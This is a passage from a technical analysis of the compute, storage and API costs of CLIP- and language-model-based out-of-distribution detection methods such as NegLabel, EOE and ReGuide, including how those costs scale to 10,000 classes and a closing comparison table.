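NegRefine also has to encode 25 joint phrases, such as "bee and tickseed sunflower", for each image, because the phrases in its score depend on the image's best-matching labels. This takes about 150 billion operations per image, or more than four passes through the image encoder.

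Storing the embeddings of every possible phrase in advance would take 13 GB, because 1,000 ID classes and about 6,400 remaining negative labels form 6.4 million pairs. An alternative is to combine three labels of each kind instead of five, which reduces the number of phrases from 25 to nine and hardly affects detection.

Software could also skip the padding. In CLIP's text encoder, each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it, so padding after a text has no effect on the embedding. Without padding, the 25 phrases might take less compute than one image pass, and ZOC's 700 words might take as much as about 15 image passes instead of 120.

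### Multimodal models during testing

Some methods that adapt to the test images add little computation. AdaNeg stores up to ten image embeddings for each label. With 11,000 labels, the embeddings take up at most 225 MB, and comparing and averaging them takes less than 1% of the computation of an image pass.

Calling a multimodal language model takes much more compute. ANTS uses LLaVA-1.5-7B, which turns a picture into 576 tokens before it processes any text. At about 14 billion operations per token, a short description takes around 9 trillion operations, or 250 image passes.

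ANTS reduces this computation by describing only likely outliers. Suppose that all outliers and 5% of ID images fall below its cut-off, and that it describes half of all these images. The descriptions then take as much compute as about 65 image passes per test image on average if outliers make up half the stream, and about seven if they make up 1%. ANTS also has to generate the similar class names for its second list.

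ReGuide sends every image to a multimodal model twice. It also requests a confidence for every ID class, so its answers get longer as the number of classes grows. With 200 classes and eight tokens per class, one image would cost about two cents at the prices assumed for EOE, or about $20,000 for a million images. With 1,000 classes, each image would cost about nine cents.

If a hosted model becomes unavailable, EOE can keep using its saved list, but ReGuide cannot score any more images. ReGuide also requires the user to send every image to the provider, which may be unacceptable for medical images.

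### From ten classes to 10,000

ImageNet-1k, with 1,000 classes, is the largest ID list in the experiments on NegLabel, NegRefine, ZOC and EOE, so any figure for 10,000 classes is an extrapolation. Compute would not be an obstacle for NegLabel at that size, because the 20,000 comparisons per image would take only about 0.06% of the compute of an image pass. The quality of the names is a greater concern, because the pool would still have only about 79,000 words and more of them would be close to an ID class.

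With 10,000 classes, EOE's far prompt would contain about 50,000 tokens of class names. This exceeds GPT-3.5-turbo-16k's limit of about 16,000 tokens, but many current models accept longer inputs. It is unknown whether a model would reliably avoid suggesting any of the 10,000 classes. The near prompt would avoid the long input but need 10,000 queries and produce up to 30,000 outlier names.

In the table, all figures are arithmetic except NegLabel's two reported times. Prices use the rates assumed for EOE.

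| Source of names | Setup for 1,000 ID classes | Added cost per image | Outside service | At 10, 1,000 and 10,000 ID classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (NegLabel) | a few minutes on one GPU (reported) | 0.03% of an image pass; detection takes about 1 ms (reported) | none | 10,010, 11,000 and 20,000 comparisons per image |
| Filtered word list (NegRefine) | about 75,000 short queries | about 4 image passes, or under 1 without padding | none with an open model | up to 11 queries per negative label at each size |
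| Caption generator (ZOC) | decoder training, once for all tasks | about 120 image passes, or about 0.4 with a stored vocabulary | none | up to 700 generated words per image at each size |
| Language model, far prompt (EOE) | 1 query, about $0.04 | under 0.01% of an image pass | during setup, if hosted | 50, 5,000 and 50,000 tokens of class names |
| Language model, near prompt (EOE) | 1,000 queries, about $0.80 | under 0.01% of an image pass | during setup, if hosted | 10, 1,000 and 10,000 queries |
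| Multimodal model for likely outliers (ANTS) | same as NegLabel | about 250 image passes per description | none with an open model | similar names for about 1, 80 and 800 ID classes |
| Multimodal model for every image (ReGuide) | a prompt | about $0.09 | for every image, if hosted | 80, 8,000 and 80,000 tokens of answers per image |
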